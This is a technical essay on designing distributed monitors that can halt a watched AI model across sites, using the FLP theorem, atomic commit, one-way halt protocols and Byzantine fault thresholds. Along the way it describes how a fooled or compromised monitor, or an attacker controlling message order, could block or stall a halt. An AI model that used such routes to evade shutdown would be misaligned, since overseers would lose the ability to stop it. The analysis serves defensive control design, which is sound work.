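If "halt" is the commit decision, one silent monitor prevents the halt, and so does one that the watched model has fooled into voting "continue". An attacker who wants the model to keep running needs to disable or deceive only one of the three monitors.

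If "continue" is the commit decision, the model keeps running only when every monitor approves. A single false alarm or a monitor that crashes before voting therefore causes a halt. Suppose there are three monitors, each unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least one is unavailable about 3 percent of the time. The monitors cannot stop the model during that time if "halt" is the commit decision, whereas if "continue" is, any vote held then stops the model even if nothing is wrong with it.

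In terms of votes, these assignments correspond to k = 3 and k = 1. Neither gives the basic rule that any two of three monitors can halt the model.

Switching the roles doesn't escape the FLP theorem. Both outcomes are possible, so atomic commitment meets all three conditions for consensus and is impossible in an asynchronous system. Its validity rule makes it even harder. If all three monitors approve and C's vote is merely late, the others are not allowed to abort, because no failure has occurred. They need to know that C has crashed before they can abort. Guerraoui and colleagues report that when at most one process may crash, the least information that suffices is a failure signal that stays green at every process unless a crash occurs and, after a crash, eventually turns red permanently at every live process. Skeen's crash reports provide this and also identify the site that failed.

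A designer might accept a halt caused by a late vote. Guerraoui and Wang describe a condition called weak validity, which permits an abort when the only failure is in the network. But the monitors still have to agree on whether the vote was late. C's approval might reach A just before A times out but reach B just after B times out. A would then let the model continue while B halted it. This mismatch is harmless only if the sites don't have to match, as when each switch stops its own copy of the model unless approval arrives.

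Guerraoui and colleagues also propose quittable consensus, in which neither vote has a special role and the processes may agree to "quit" if a failure has occurred. Monitors could treat "quit" as an instruction to halt, so a crash would lead to the cautious outcome without giving each monitor a veto. They would still need outside information that eventually either correctly indicates a failure or is enough to solve ordinary consensus.

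### Constable's endless run

Constable's weaker kind of nonblocking doesn't require crash reports, and protocols can achieve it in an asynchronous system. But Constable proved that any deterministic, effectively nonblocking consensus protocol that tolerates one failure has a run that never reaches a decision, even if no process fails. A program can compute this run to any length.

Constable's construction is more concrete than the original theorem because its endless run belongs to protocols that engineers can build, while the one in the original proof belongs to a protocol that cannot exist. The original proof also gives no general way to recognise a bivalent state, one from which both decisions are still reachable, because whether a state is bivalent depends on all the system's possible futures. Every effectively nonblocking protocol has, by definition, a procedure that finds a path to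 a decision, and Constable's construction uses that procedure.

For monitors A, B and C, the construction begins with the four starts used in the FLP proof, from three votes for "continue" to three for "halt", and again assumes that the protocol follows any unanimous vote. For each start and each monitor, it finds a run in which the other two decide without that monitor, which takes at most twelve trial runs. As in the FLP proof, at least one start must allow both outcomes, and the construction uses the trial runs to find one. The scheduler then has two computed runs from that start, one ending in "halt" and one in "continue".

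Suppose it is B's turn to receive a message. The scheduler calculates what could happen if B received it immediately. If both decisions would still be possible, the scheduler delivers the message. If only "continue" would be possible, it follows its other run, the one towards "halt", one step at a time and repeats the calculation after each step. By the same reasoning as in the FLP proof, it will find a moment when it can deliver the message and keep both decisions possible. Repeating this for each monitor in turn produces the endless run.

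Whoever controls the order of messages can therefore, in principle, keep such a protocol undecided indefinitely without corrupting any messages. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) makes the same point about the scheduler in the FLP proof. Constable observes that the attack works because the protocol is provably correct. An attacker can use the proof that the protocol can always reach a decision to calculate how to prevent one. According to Constable, the attack is practical on certain kinds of networks.

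However, the attacker must know the protocol and the state of every monitor, and it must control all the messages between them without interruption. It also needs a starting state from which both outcomes are possible. If the protocol always follows a unanimous vote and all three monitors vote "halt", only one outcome is possible, so the construction cannot begin. The monitors are most vulnerable when they disagree, as they may well do about a model whose behaviour is hard to judge.

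### Blocking or running for ever

A deterministic consensus protocol that always reaches a decision when nothing fails must have a state in which one failure can leave the remaining processes unable to decide. This is the blocking theorem named after Robbert van Renesse of Cornell. Without such a state, the protocol would be nonblocking, and by Constable's theorem it could run forever even if nothing failed.

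In an asynchronous system, the designer of a deterministic protocol therefore has to choose between one that a crash can block and one that might never reach a decision. Two-phase commit always finishes if every monitor stays up, but a crash at the wrong moment can block it. With a majority protocol like Paxos, any two of three monitors can still decide after the third has crashed, but the monitors might exchange messages forever without deciding.

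For halting a model, the risk that the protocol runs endlessly seems much easier to accept than the risk of blocking. Monitors will crash from time to time, and an attacker can exploit a blocking protocol by disabling one monitor at the right moment. With a nonblocking protocol, the attacker has to keep controlling when messages arrive for as long as it wants the model to run, and a decision becomes possible again as soon as it loses that control. But under either protocol, the model keeps running until the monitors decide, unless the switches are built to stop it by default.

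## When halting is a consensus problem and when it is not

Two-phase commit, three-phase commit and Paxos all treat "continue" as a decision that the monitors reach and then cannot change. A halting system rarely needs such a decision, because the model keeps running until something stops it. In a one-way halt, "halt" is the only final decision, and "continue" just means that no halt has happened yet. The FLP theorem does not apply to this design, and a short protocol implements it in the same asynchronous system in which consensus is impossible.

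### The argument, premise by premise

- The theorem covers a task only if two outcomes are both possible, both are final, they exclude each other, and every run must produce one of them.
- "Halt" is final. A stopped site stays stopped unless somebody restarts it, and restarting is not part of the protocol.
- "Continue" is not final. No monitor or switch records it as a decision, and a model that is running now may still be halted in a minute.
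- A run in which nobody ever decides is therefore acceptable if too few monitors voted to halt.
- A site that is still running does not contradict one that has stopped, provided that it stops later.

The premises about "halt" and "continue" describe one design and may not hold for another. Where they do hold, the FLP proof fails at a specific step. Consider two of the proof's starting configurations, with k = 2. Only A votes to halt in the first, while both A and B do in the second. C prefers to continue in both. Now suppose B is silent.

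Under consensus, A and C must decide without B, and they must decide the same way in both cases because they cannot tell the cases apart. The proof uses this to find a starting state with two possible outcomes. Under a one-way halt, A and C have only one halt vote between them, so they do nothing. If B's halt vote arrives an hour later, the model stops then, and no monitor has to reverse an earlier decision. If B crashed before sending its vote, the monitors only ever receive one halt vote, so the rule doesn't call for a halt.

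### Conclusions that later votes cannot overturn

Under the CALM theorem from database research, set out in *Keeping CALM* (2019), a program running on separate computers can give consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if more information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. "Two monitors have voted to halt" is a monotonic conclusion, but "fewer than two monitors will ever vote to halt" is not, because one more vote can make it false.

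*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks that allow several results and illustrates it with a small election. Three voters each cast one unchangeable ballot for candidate a or candidate b. After one ballot for each, announcing that there is no winner yet is safe, since a later result adds to that announcement without contradicting it. But if "no winner" is itself a final result, announcing it requires what Hellerstein calls a commitment, an irrevocable choice that rules out the other results. Here, that amounts to closing the polls before the third ballot arrives. Locks and consensus protocols enforce such commitments.

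Halt votes must be as permanent as the ballots in this election. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, call a property stable if it stays true once it has become true. "At least two monitors have voted to halt" is stable, but "at least two monitors currently want a halt" can become false again. If A votes to halt and withdraws the vote an hour later, at about the moment when B votes to halt, it may be unclear whether the two votes overlapped. Miller and Choi, in *Breakpoints and Halting in Distributed Programs*, point out that separate machines have no single time reference that could settle this. One switch might register an overlap while another does not, and the sites would then disagree.

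People who build multi-agent AI systems do not seem to know about these results. Meiklejohn (2026) reviewed the field in May in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, and listed coordination avoidance among the ideas from distributed systems that the field had not yet applied.

### Four halting specifications

The criterion that Albouy and colleagues published in April 2026 rules out agreement on a vector, and it can also classify halting designs. It depends only on a run's output set, which is the set of distinct decisions its processes make. If Dublin and Singapore both decide to halt, the output set is {halt}, and if no process decides, it is empty.

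A task is defined by a list of permitted output sets, each of which must occur in some run. Two sets are linked if one contains the other. As with vectors, the task can be solved despite crashes only if every set in the list can be reached from every other by following these links.

When two outcomes are linked, some processes can act on one and some on the other without harm. For example, if some processes act as though the run will produce nothing and others act as though it will produce {halt}, the result is {halt}, which is on the list of allowed outcomes. But if some act on {halt} and others on {continue}, the result contains both decisions, which consensus forbids.

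*Tight Conditions for Binary-Output Tasks under Crashes* (Albouy, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) covers every list of output sets for tasks with two possible decisions and shows how many crashes each task tolerates. Four of these tasks correspond to ways of specifying a halt.

| Allowed results | Connected? | Crashes tolerated in an asynchronous system | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
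| {halt} or {continue} | no | none | nothing (this is consensus) |
| nothing or {halt} | yes | any number | a final "continue" |
| nothing, {halt} or {continue} | yes | any number | termination |
| {halt}, {continue} or both | yes | all but one process | agreement |

With synchronous timing, even "{halt} or {continue}" is solvable as long as one process survives. The one-way halt, "nothing or {halt}", is solvable without synchronous timing.

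If sites may decide "halt", decide "continue" or never decide, but no two may decide differently, a final "continue" is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose each of three monitors, A, B and C, casts one permanent vote, and a site decides as soon as it has two matching votes. Two sites can never decide differently, because three votes cannot include two of each kind. But if C crashes before voting and A and B disagree, no site ever decides. A final "continue" also rules out a later halt in the same vote, so this design is better suited to approving a single action than to supervising a model that runs for weeks.

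The easiest design to build allows both decisions in one run. Each site follows its own monitor, so Dublin may halt permanently while Singapore makes a final decision to continue. That may be acceptable if the sites do unrelated work, but it won't stop a model that can continue its Dublin work from Singapore.

### What the criterion leaves out

A positive result from the criterion doesn't show that a useful protocol exists, because the criterion doesn't depend on the votes. Albouy and colleagues prove their positive results with a general algorithm in which the speed of messages determines the outcome. For "nothing or {halt}" with one possible crash, the algorithm could make A and B leaders. Each leader announces that it is ready to move from "nothing" to "halt" and then waits for a period it chooses. If the leader has received both announcements by the end of that period, it orders a halt.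 Otherwise, it orders nothing. This satisfies the specification, but it might stop a harmless model because the network was fast, or leave a dangerous one running because the network was slow.

Requiring the outcome to depend on the monitors' proposals can make a solvable task impossible. Suppose each monitor proposes one of three shutdown procedures, and the sites may use at most two different procedures in total. The task is solvable with any number of crashes if the sites may ignore the proposals, but two possible crashes are enough to make it impossible if the sites may use only procedures that some monitor proposed.

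The criterion also doesn't require every working process to decide. A run in which Dublin halts and Singapore keeps the model running forever counts as {halt}, because Singapore never makes a contrary decision. A halting protocol must therefore also guarantee that if one site stops, all working sites stop, and that enough halt votes lead to a stop.

### A protocol for the one-way halt

The following protocol meets both conditions when the only faults are crashes.

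1. A monitor that reaches the verdict "halt" sends its vote to every switch and never withdraws it. A monitor that wants the model to continue sends nothing.
2. Each switch keeps a list of the monitors whose halt votes it has received, either directly or through another switch.
3. When a switch has votes from k different monitors, it forwards those votes to every other switch. Only then does it stop the model at its own site.

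If one switch stops the model, every working switch eventually does too. Suppose Dublin's switch stops the model. It must already have held k votes and forwarded them to all the other switches, even if it crashed a moment later. The network eventually delivers every message sent to a working process, so the switches in Singapore and Toronto, if they are working, also receive k votes, forward them and stop the model.

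Suppose k monitors vote to halt and finish sending their votes. Every working switch eventually receives all k votes and stops the model. If f of the n monitors have crashed, k votes are still possible only if k is at most n − f. With three monitors and one crash, k can be at most 2.

A switch also never stops the model on fewer than k votes, because a process that can only crash doesn't fabricate votes. A compromised monitor might fabricate them, so tolerating such a monitor requires different thresholds.

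The protocol uses no clocks or crash reports, and no process waits for any particular other process, so it has no window of vulnerability. The scheduler can delay the halt but could prevent it only by withholding a message forever, which the premises of the FLP theorem rule out.

The forwarding step is a form of reliable broadcast, a standard way to ensure that either all working processes receive a message or none do. In Chandra and Toueg's version, from *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, a process that receives a message for the first time relays it to everyone before acting on it. This works even if all but one of the processes crash.

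Each site has to relay the votes before it acts on them. If Dublin stopped the model and lost power before forwarding the votes, the model might keep running in Singapore. Dublin could easily lose power this way if its switch runs on the same hardware that it shuts down.

Monitors can also crash while sending votes. Suppose A's vote reaches Dublin but A crashes before sending it to Singapore, and B also votes to halt. Dublin then has two votes and forwards both, so Singapore stops too. If A and B both crash while sending, Dublin might have only A's vote and Singapore only B's. Switches can handle this case by forwarding each vote as soon as it arrives instead of waiting until they have k.

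All this depends on message delivery. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) states that reliable broadcast can tolerate any number of crashes if the network still delivers what a process sent before it crashed. If the network can lose messages, a crashed switch cannot resend the votes it forwarded, so the monitors should keep resending their votes. Hellerstein likewise treats consistency as a safety property. It guarantees that the sites can still reach a common state, but they need a protocol and message delivery to do so.

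The protocol needs few messages. With three monitors and three switches, the monitors send at most nine and the switches send each other at most six. But the protocol sets no deadline, so the model may stop in Dublin an hour before it stops in Singapore.

### A single switch that counts the votes

If one switch controls the model everywhere, there are no other sites to keep consistent, and the switch stops the model when the second halt vote arrives. To make "continue" a final decision too, the switch could wait for any two of the three votes, halt the model if both are for "halt", and otherwise let it continue. As Hellerstein observes, a choice that belongs to a single participant needs no coordination with the others.

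This does not contradict the FLP theorem, which assumes that any one process may crash, including the one that makes the decision. The switch always reaches a verdict if only monitors can crash, but it may never reach one if it can crash too. The design avoids the agreement problem by making the switch a single point of failure.

Even here, a final "continue" can keep the model running when most monitors vote to halt. Suppose A and B vote to halt and C votes to continue. If the votes of A and C arrive first, the switch decides to continue, and B's vote comes too late to change that. A switch with a one-way halt would let the model run a little longer, then stop it when B's vote arrived.

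### A definite verdict to continue

Some designs need a final "continue". Suppose an agent working across several sites asks for clearance to delete a customer's database. Every site must eventually receive the same final answer, yes or no, even if a monitor has crashed. This is a consensus problem, so the FLP theorem applies.

A small change in the requirements makes the FLP theorem apply again. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes terminating reliable broadcast, in which one process sends a message and all the others must eventually agree on either that message or "no message". This is equivalent to consensus with "no message" as the default. Without the "no message" option, the problem becomes the ordinary reliable broadcast that the halting protocol uses, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to establish that no message is coming.

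Often the agent can wait for approval before deleting anything. "Approve" then becomes the one-way decision, and silence means "not yet". The allowed results are nothing or {approve}, and the same protocol works with approvals in place of halt votes. Crashes can then delay the agent's work, but they cannot allow an unapproved deletion. Permission that expires applies the same idea to running the model itself.

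### Pausing and resuming

A halt that monitors can reverse is harder to coordinate. Suppose monitor A orders a pause, but monitor B classifies the alarm as false and orders the model to resume. The Dublin site receives the pause first and the resume order second, so it ends up running. The Singapore site receives them in the opposite order and ends up paused. Both sites have received every message, so no later delivery will correct the mismatch.

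Two commands commute if carrying them out in either order has the same effect. *State-Machine Replication for Planet-Scale Systems (Extended Version)* (2020) treats two sequences of commands as equivalent if they contain the same commands and put those that don't commute in the same order. Two halts commute, so their order doesn't matter for the one-way halt, but the order of a pause and a resume does matter because they don't commute.

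Atomic broadcast means making every site carry out the same commands in the same order. Chandra and Toueg prove that it is equivalent to consensus: a solution to either problem can be turned into a solution to the other. For example, monitors can use atomic broadcast to reach consensus if each broadcasts its verdict and all adopt the verdict that comes first in the common order. Since the FLP theorem shows that consensus is not always possible in an asynchronous system with one crash, atomic broadcast is not always possible there either.

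A designer who doesn't need every switch to process messages in the same order can instead number the periods in which the model runs. Any two monitors can pause period 1, but only one human operator can start period 2, and a switch that has learned of period 2 ignores votes left over from period 1. The possible states then form a single sequence: running in period 1, paused in period 1, running in period 2, and so on. Switches only move forward through this sequence, so two switches that have received the same messages are in the same state, whatever order the messages arrived in. Miller and Choi number their halts for a similar reason. Each process remembers the latest number it has seen and ignores any halt command that doesn't have a higher one.

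This gives the sites the same final state, though their histories can differ. If Singapore receives notice of period 2 before it receives the votes to pause period 1, it never pauses. A monitor that hasn't yet received that notice might also cast an urgent vote against period 1. The switches would ignore the vote, and the monitor would have to vote again after the notice arrived. If the operator's machine fails during a pause, the model stays paused, which is probably the better way for this design to fail.

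### Choosing between two shutdown procedures

Monitors may still need consensus even when they all want the model to stop. Suppose a switch can either cut the power immediately or drain the site, which means finishing the requests in progress and saving the records first. If all sites must use the same procedure, and must settle on one even after a crash, the allowed results are {cut} and {drain}. Neither set contains the other, so the task is as impossible as choosing between "halt" and "continue".

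Adding "nothing" to the allowed results makes the task solvable, but the model can then keep running because the monitors have not agreed on how to stop it. This happens if A votes to cut, B votes to drain and C has crashed, since neither procedure has two votes.

It is better to start every shutdown by draining, which a cut may then follow, and to count a vote to cut as a vote to drain as well. A and B then have two votes for draining, so the sites start to shut down. If another vote to cut arrives later, the switches cut the power. The forwarding protocol works for both stages because a cut adds to the earlier decision instead of contradicting it. However, a site may spend time draining when an immediate cut would have been safer. If that delay is unacceptable, the designer can choose one procedure in advance and have the monitors vote only on whether to stop.

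### A halt in the middle of a task

Stopping a model can itself do damage. Suppose agents at two sites are transferring money between two accounts. The Dublin site has debited one account, but the Singapore site has not yet credited the other. If both sites stop now, the money is missing from both accounts.

Miller and Choi solved part of this problem for programmers who need to stop a distributed program and inspect it. A process that decides to halt sends a halt marker on each outgoing channel and then stops. Any process that receives a new marker does the same. The processes stop at different moments, but their halted states are consistent, in that every message a process has received was sent before its sender halted. Messages still in transit remain in the channels, so the instruction to credit the account is not lost, and the agents could complete the transfer after a restart.

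The algorithm assumes that channels make no errors and deliver messages in order, and that every process can reach every other. Miller and Choi guarantee the last condition by adding a debugger process connected in both directions to every other process. Without it, a process at the end of a one-way pipeline could not send a halt message to the processes before it. Switches need similar connections to forward votes.

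But a consistent state is not necessarily a safe one. If the money must not stay in transit, the two sites must agree either to complete the transfer or to undo it. This is the transaction commit problem that Fischer and colleagues began with, and their theorem applies to it in full. A fixed rule such as "always undo" removes the choice, but only works if each site can reverse its own steps. Otherwise, the designer has to break the task into steps after which it is safe to stop, or accept that some halts will do damage.

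### The objection about split votes

One might object that the one-way halt avoids the FLP theorem by guaranteeing no decision in the hard cases. If A votes to halt, C does not, and B has crashed, a consensus protocol would still have to decide whether to halt. The one-way halt makes no decision, so the model keeps running.

That is true, but settling the question would rarely help. By setting k = 2, the designer has already decided that one halt vote isn't enough. If the monitors could reach consensus here, they would either let the model continue, as it would have anyway, or halt it on a single monitor's vote, which the threshold was meant to prevent. A designer who wants the model to stop in this situation should lower k or make silence a reason to stop. A one-way halt gives no assurance that the question is closed, which matters only if something irreversible depends on the answer, as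 with the database deletion.

The objection is more serious if the monitors confer before they vote. Suppose A, B and C exchange arguments and send their votes only once they have settled on a joint verdict. They then have to solve consensus before the halting protocol can start, and they may never finish, even if the switches follow the protocol correctly. To keep the guarantee, each monitor must be able to send a halt vote without the others' agreement. Monitors can still share evidence, as long as none has to wait for a reply before voting.

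## How many monitors are needed when one is compromised

The forwarding protocol assumes that a faulty monitor can only fall silent. A compromised monitor can also vote to halt a harmless model, or send conflicting messages to Dublin and Singapore. The FLP theorem applies even if the only possible fault is one monitor crashing, and digital signatures don't get around it, as Roughgarden explains in *Foundations of Blockchains* (2021). Tolerating a compromised monitor imposes separate minimums on the number of monitors. A designer can meet those minimums by adding monitors, but adding monitors doesn't get around the FLP theorem.

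### One switch that counts votes

Suppose one working switch counts the votes, and an attacker controls up to f of the n monitors.

- The compromised monitors must not be able to stop the model by themselves. They can cast f halt votes, so k must be at least f + 1.
- They must not be able to prevent a stop that all the honest monitors want. Withheld votes count the same as votes lost to crashes, so k can again be at most n − f.

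A threshold k can meet both conditions only if f + 1 is at most n − f, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Three monitors with k = 2 are therefore enough to tolerate one compromised monitor. No other threshold works with three monitors, as the case of a compromised C shows.

| k | C votes to halt a harmless model | C stays silent about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the model stops on C's vote alone | A or B can stop the model |
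| 2 | the model stops only if A or B also raises a false alarm | A and B can stop the model together |
| 3 | the model stops only if A and B both raise false alarms | the model never stops |

As under atomic commitment, one monitor can force a halt when k = 1 and block one when k = 3.

The switch must also know which monitor sent each vote, or C could send several under different names. Bracha and Toueg assume this too in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, because otherwise one malicious process could impersonate the whole system.

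### Honest monitors that miss the danger

The second condition assumes that every honest monitor recognises the danger. If up to m of them miss it, only n − f − m halt votes are certain, so k can be at most n − f − m, and n must be at least 2f + m + 1.

Three monitors are no longer enough if the watched model fools B while C is compromised. A votes to halt, but B detects nothing wrong and C does not vote, so the switch receives only one of the two votes it needs. With a fourth monitor, D, and k still at 2, A and D can stop the model.

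Each compromised monitor adds two to the number of monitors required, while each fooled monitor adds one. The calculation assumes that a fooled monitor can only withhold its vote, but a compromised one can withhold its vote or cast a false one, and the design must allow for both.

Honest monitors can also raise false alarms. In the table above, C and one mistaken monitor can halt a harmless model when k = 2. If up to j honest monitors may raise a false alarm at once, k must be at least f + j + 1 and n must be at least 2f + m + j + 1. When f = m = j = 1, this requires five monitors and k = 3.

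The designer can choose values for f, m and j but cannot easily check that the values are right. A trick that fools one monitor may fool several, and some dangers may be visible to only one.

### Many switches and signed votes

With several switches, C can send its halt vote to Dublin and nothing to Singapore. The forwarding protocol already handles this, because a monitor that crashes while sending has the same effect. But the protocol assumes that switches fail only by crashing, so any report Dublin sends of C's vote is accurate.

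An attacker who also controls a switch could use it to forge votes. Digital signatures prevent this. Each monitor signs its halt vote, and a switch stops the model only when it holds valid signatures from k different monitors. Any switch can check the signatures, no matter who forwarded them. The signed text should name the model and the period of operation, so that nobody can reuse an old vote.

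Three monitors are still enough when one is compromised. A compromised switch in Toronto can withhold votes from the other sites or leave the model running at its own site, and no voting rule can prevent this. But it cannot stop the model in Dublin or Singapore without k real votes. If Dublin's switch is honest and stops the model, it has already sent the other switches all the proof they need to do the same.

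*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) uses much the same method to keep a common clock among processors. A processor may advance the clock only with proof that enough others are ready. In the journal version, the proof is a list of f + 1 claims, each signed by a different processor. The clock needs 2f + 1 processors if they sign their messages and 3f + 1 if they don't. Like a one-way halt, the clock only moves forward, and halting needs the same numbers of monitors.

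### Repeating votes without signatures

Without signatures, Singapore cannot check Dublin's report that C voted to halt. It can rely on the monitors instead, provided that they repeat one another's votes:

1. A monitor that reaches the verdict "halt" sends "halt" to every monitor and every switch.
2. A monitor that has received "halt" from f + 1 different monitors also sends "halt" to everyone, whatever its own verdict, unless it has already done so.
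3. A switch stops the model when it has received "halt" from 2f + 1 different monitors.

These thresholds come from the last stage of Gabriel Bracha's reliable broadcast protocol. *Two More Algorithms for Randomized Signature-Free Asynchronous Binary Byzantine Consensus* (Crain, 2020) gives the same rule for single-bit votes.

With four monitors and f = 1, a monitor repeats a halt vote after receiving it from two others, and a switch stops the model after receiving halt votes from three monitors. Suppose A and B vote to halt, the watched model has fooled D, and C is compromised and stays silent. D receives two halt votes and repeats them, so every switch receives votes from A, B and D and stops the model. If C alone votes to halt, no other monitor repeats its vote. The first honest monitor to send "halt" must have reached that verdict itself, because the compromised monitors can supply only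 f votes and a repeat requires f + 1.

The rule also ensures that if one site stops the model, every site with a working switch eventually does too. Suppose Dublin stops it. Dublin's switch has received "halt" votes from 2f + 1 monitors, at least f + 1 of them honest, and the honest ones sent the same vote to everyone. Every honest monitor therefore receives at least f + 1 "halt" votes and sends "halt" too. All working switches eventually receive votes from all n − f honest monitors. These votes are enough to stop the model if n − f is at least 2f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

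With three monitors, a switch that waits for three votes may wait forever for C. Other rules fail too if the attacker can control one monitor and one switch. Suppose A votes to halt, B does not, and C is compromised. C votes to halt in its messages to A and Dublin but behaves towards B and Singapore as if it had never voted. B's messages to A and Dublin are slow. Dublin has to stop the model, because A and C might be the honest monitors and B the compromised one. Singapore then has to stop it as well.

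But Singapore would receive the same messages if C were honest and had never voted, while A and Dublin's switch were compromised and lying about C. In that case no honest monitor has voted to halt, so Singapore must let the model run. Because Singapore cannot tell the two cases apart, it cannot satisfy both requirements. A signature would let it distinguish them, since only C could have signed C's vote.

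Bracha's full protocol lets one process broadcast any message, so it must handle a sender that gives different processes different messages. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) describes the extra stage that does this, in which each process echoes only the first message it receives from the sender. No process votes for a message until n − f processes have echoed it or f + 1 have voted for it. According to *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024), a compromised sender can then either send nothing or send the same message to every honest process. Monitors cannot vote against halting, so halting needs only the voting stage.

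The repetition adds few messages in a small group. With four monitors and three switches, each monitor sends its vote at most once to each of the three other monitors and the three switches, for a total of at most 24 messages. According to *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026), the number of messages any deterministic reliable broadcast needs in the worst case grows with the square of the number of participants. This growth matters mainly for much larger groups.

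### Why consensus needs a fourth monitor

If "continue" is also a final decision, at least four monitors are needed when one is compromised, even with signatures. Bracha and Toueg prove that consensus in an asynchronous system needs at least 3f + 1 processes to tolerate f compromised ones. Their bound holds even for protocols that decide only with probability 1, which the FLP theorem permits. Dwork and colleagues prove the same bound for partial synchrony, with or without signatures. If processes can fail only by crashing, 2f + 1 are enough under partial synchrony.

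The difference comes from the overlap between groups of voters. A monitor cannot wait for more than n − f votes, because the compromised monitors may never send theirs. With n = 4 and f = 1, it can wait for three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at most one of these is compromised, so at least one honest monitor belongs to both. If honest monitors never support both decisions, one group cannot support "halt" while another supports "continue".

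With three monitors, each can wait for only two votes, including its own. Suppose A wants to halt, B wants to continue, and messages between them are slow. C, the compromised monitor, sends "halt" to A and "continue" to B. A counts two votes for "halt" and B counts two for "continue", so they make contradictory final decisions. C's is the only vote that both A and B counted. Even if C signed both versions, A and B would not discover the conflict until they compared messages, after both had decided.

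If up to f of n monitors may be compromised, any two groups of n − f monitors share at least n − 2f members. This overlap must exceed f to guarantee that it includes an honest monitor, so n must be at least 3f + 1. A one-way halt has no "continue" group that could conflict with the "halt" group, so two groups of halt voters don't need to share an honest member, though each must include at least one.

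| Task with f compromised monitors | Monitors needed | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way halt, one working switch | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| One-way halt, many switches, signed votes | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| One-way halt, many switches, some possibly compromised, no signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Consensus, asynchronous (with probability 1) or partially synchronous | 3f + 1 | 4 |

Special hardware or isolated software can reduce the number of monitors needed for consensus. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) describes a partially synchronous system in which every machine has a protected component that an attacker cannot reach. The system needs only 2f + 1 machines, plus one for each machine that may be recovering at the same time. Recovering machines add to the total in the same way as the m fooled monitors above, because they are honest but temporarily unusable. Hammar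 calls the isolation of the protected component the strongest assumption in the design, and the lower number would not hold if an attacker broke into that component.

### Putting every AI decision to a vote

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to apply Byzantine consensus to AI systems in general. They would replace a single model with 3f + 1 AI modules that receive the same input, run in isolation and each propose an action or answer. A consensus layer then chooses the output. The modules should differ in design and training data so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. Tolerating one bad module takes four modules, and so roughly four times the computing. deVadoss and Artzt work through examples but don't test the design.

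The consensus layer could be a simple vote counter, but for high assurance they favour a protocol such as PBFT, from Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). In their adaptation, a leader proposes an output and the modules confirm it in two further rounds of messages. This suits a system that must choose an action at every moment. If monitors can only halt a model, the protocol would delay the halt until a leader proposed it and, if the leader failed, until the others replaced it.

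deVadoss and Artzt also promise more than consensus can deliver. They write that agreement on a correct outcome is assured as long as most modules are correct. But three honest modules out of five are a majority, and five modules can tolerate only one compromised module, not two. Even within the limit, consensus guarantees a particular outcome only if all the honest modules start with the same proposal. Suppose A and B propose braking, D proposes to continue, and a compromised C also says "continue". Three of the four modules are honest, yet the protocol may settle on either action.

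Their rule for five modules and one fault has a similar gap. It would allow an action after three or four modules have approved it. If the modules decide among themselves, four approvals are necessary, because two groups of three may have only the compromised module in common.

Their main example is a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four of them classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and vote to continue. The fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake. The car continues, and deVadoss and Artzt present this as the system correctly overruling a faulty module. They also give the reverse case, in which one module overlooks an obstacle and the others stop the car.

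The vote alone doesn't show that the fifth module is wrong, since it might be the only one with a sensor that can tell a person from a bag. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a majority rule can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects, but they argue that Byzantine protocols tend to avoid missing dangers because they take no action without enough votes. That holds only when acting is the dangerous choice. If braking is the action that needs the votes, the car keeps moving when there are too few.

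A majority rule gives the two errors equal weight, although hitting a person is far worse than braking for a bag. To illustrate the possible harm with invented numbers, suppose the five modules are honest and make independent mistakes, and each recognises a person 80 percent of the time and mistakes a bag for a person 5 percent of the time.

| Votes needed to brake | People missed | Needless stops for bags |
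|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 (a majority) | 5.8% | 0.12% |

If one object in a hundred is a person, requiring two votes is better than requiring three when missing a person is more than about 41 times as bad as stopping needlessly. Few people would put the ratio that low. Requiring two votes also prevents one compromised module from stopping the car alone. With five voters and f = 1, the limits on k derived earlier allow any threshold from two to four, so protecting against a compromised module doesn't require a majority. For monitors that watch a dangerous model, the lowest permitted threshold, k = f + 1, is likewise the natural choice when a missed halt is much worse than a needless one.

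With a threshold of two, a single vote to brake still doesn't stop the car. If one vote were enough, any one compromised module could stop the car, and with these numbers that would be worthwhile only if missing a person were more than about 3,150 times as bad as a needless stop. A designer can instead give a single vote a smaller effect, such as slowing the car or, for a deployed model, blocking its riskiest actions while a person looks at the evidence. deVadoss and Artzt suggest handing control to a person or a safe mode when the modules cannot agree or when they detect an anomaly. But a vote of four to one counts as agreement, so the designer would have to make a single warning enough to trigger a review.

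## Monitors that each see only part of the system

So far, we have assumed that every monitor reads all of the watched model's outputs and its whole action log. In a large deployment, monitor A might see only what the model does in Dublin, B only its actions in Singapore and C only those in Toronto. Sending every event to one central monitor would avoid these partial views, but it creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure, according to *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification* by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues. Theorists in runtime verification, the study of how to check a system against a rule while the system runs, have worked out what monitors with partial views can establish when messages are slow and monitors can fail.

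### Fragments, verdicts and a combining rule

In the basic setting, each monitor starts with a fragment of the record, exchanges information with the others and gives one verdict from a fixed list, such as "true" or "false". A fixed rule then classifies the record as legal or illegal based on how many monitors gave each verdict, regardless of which ones. The monitors don't have to agree with one another. They only have to ensure that a legal record and an illegal one never produce the same counts.

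Any number of monitors may crash, so none of them can safely wait for another. The record consists of the fragments held by the monitors that take part, so an approval seen only by a monitor that crashed at the start doesn't count. In the proofs, monitors communicate through a shared memory. Monitors that exchange messages can simulate such a memory if fewer than half of them can crash.

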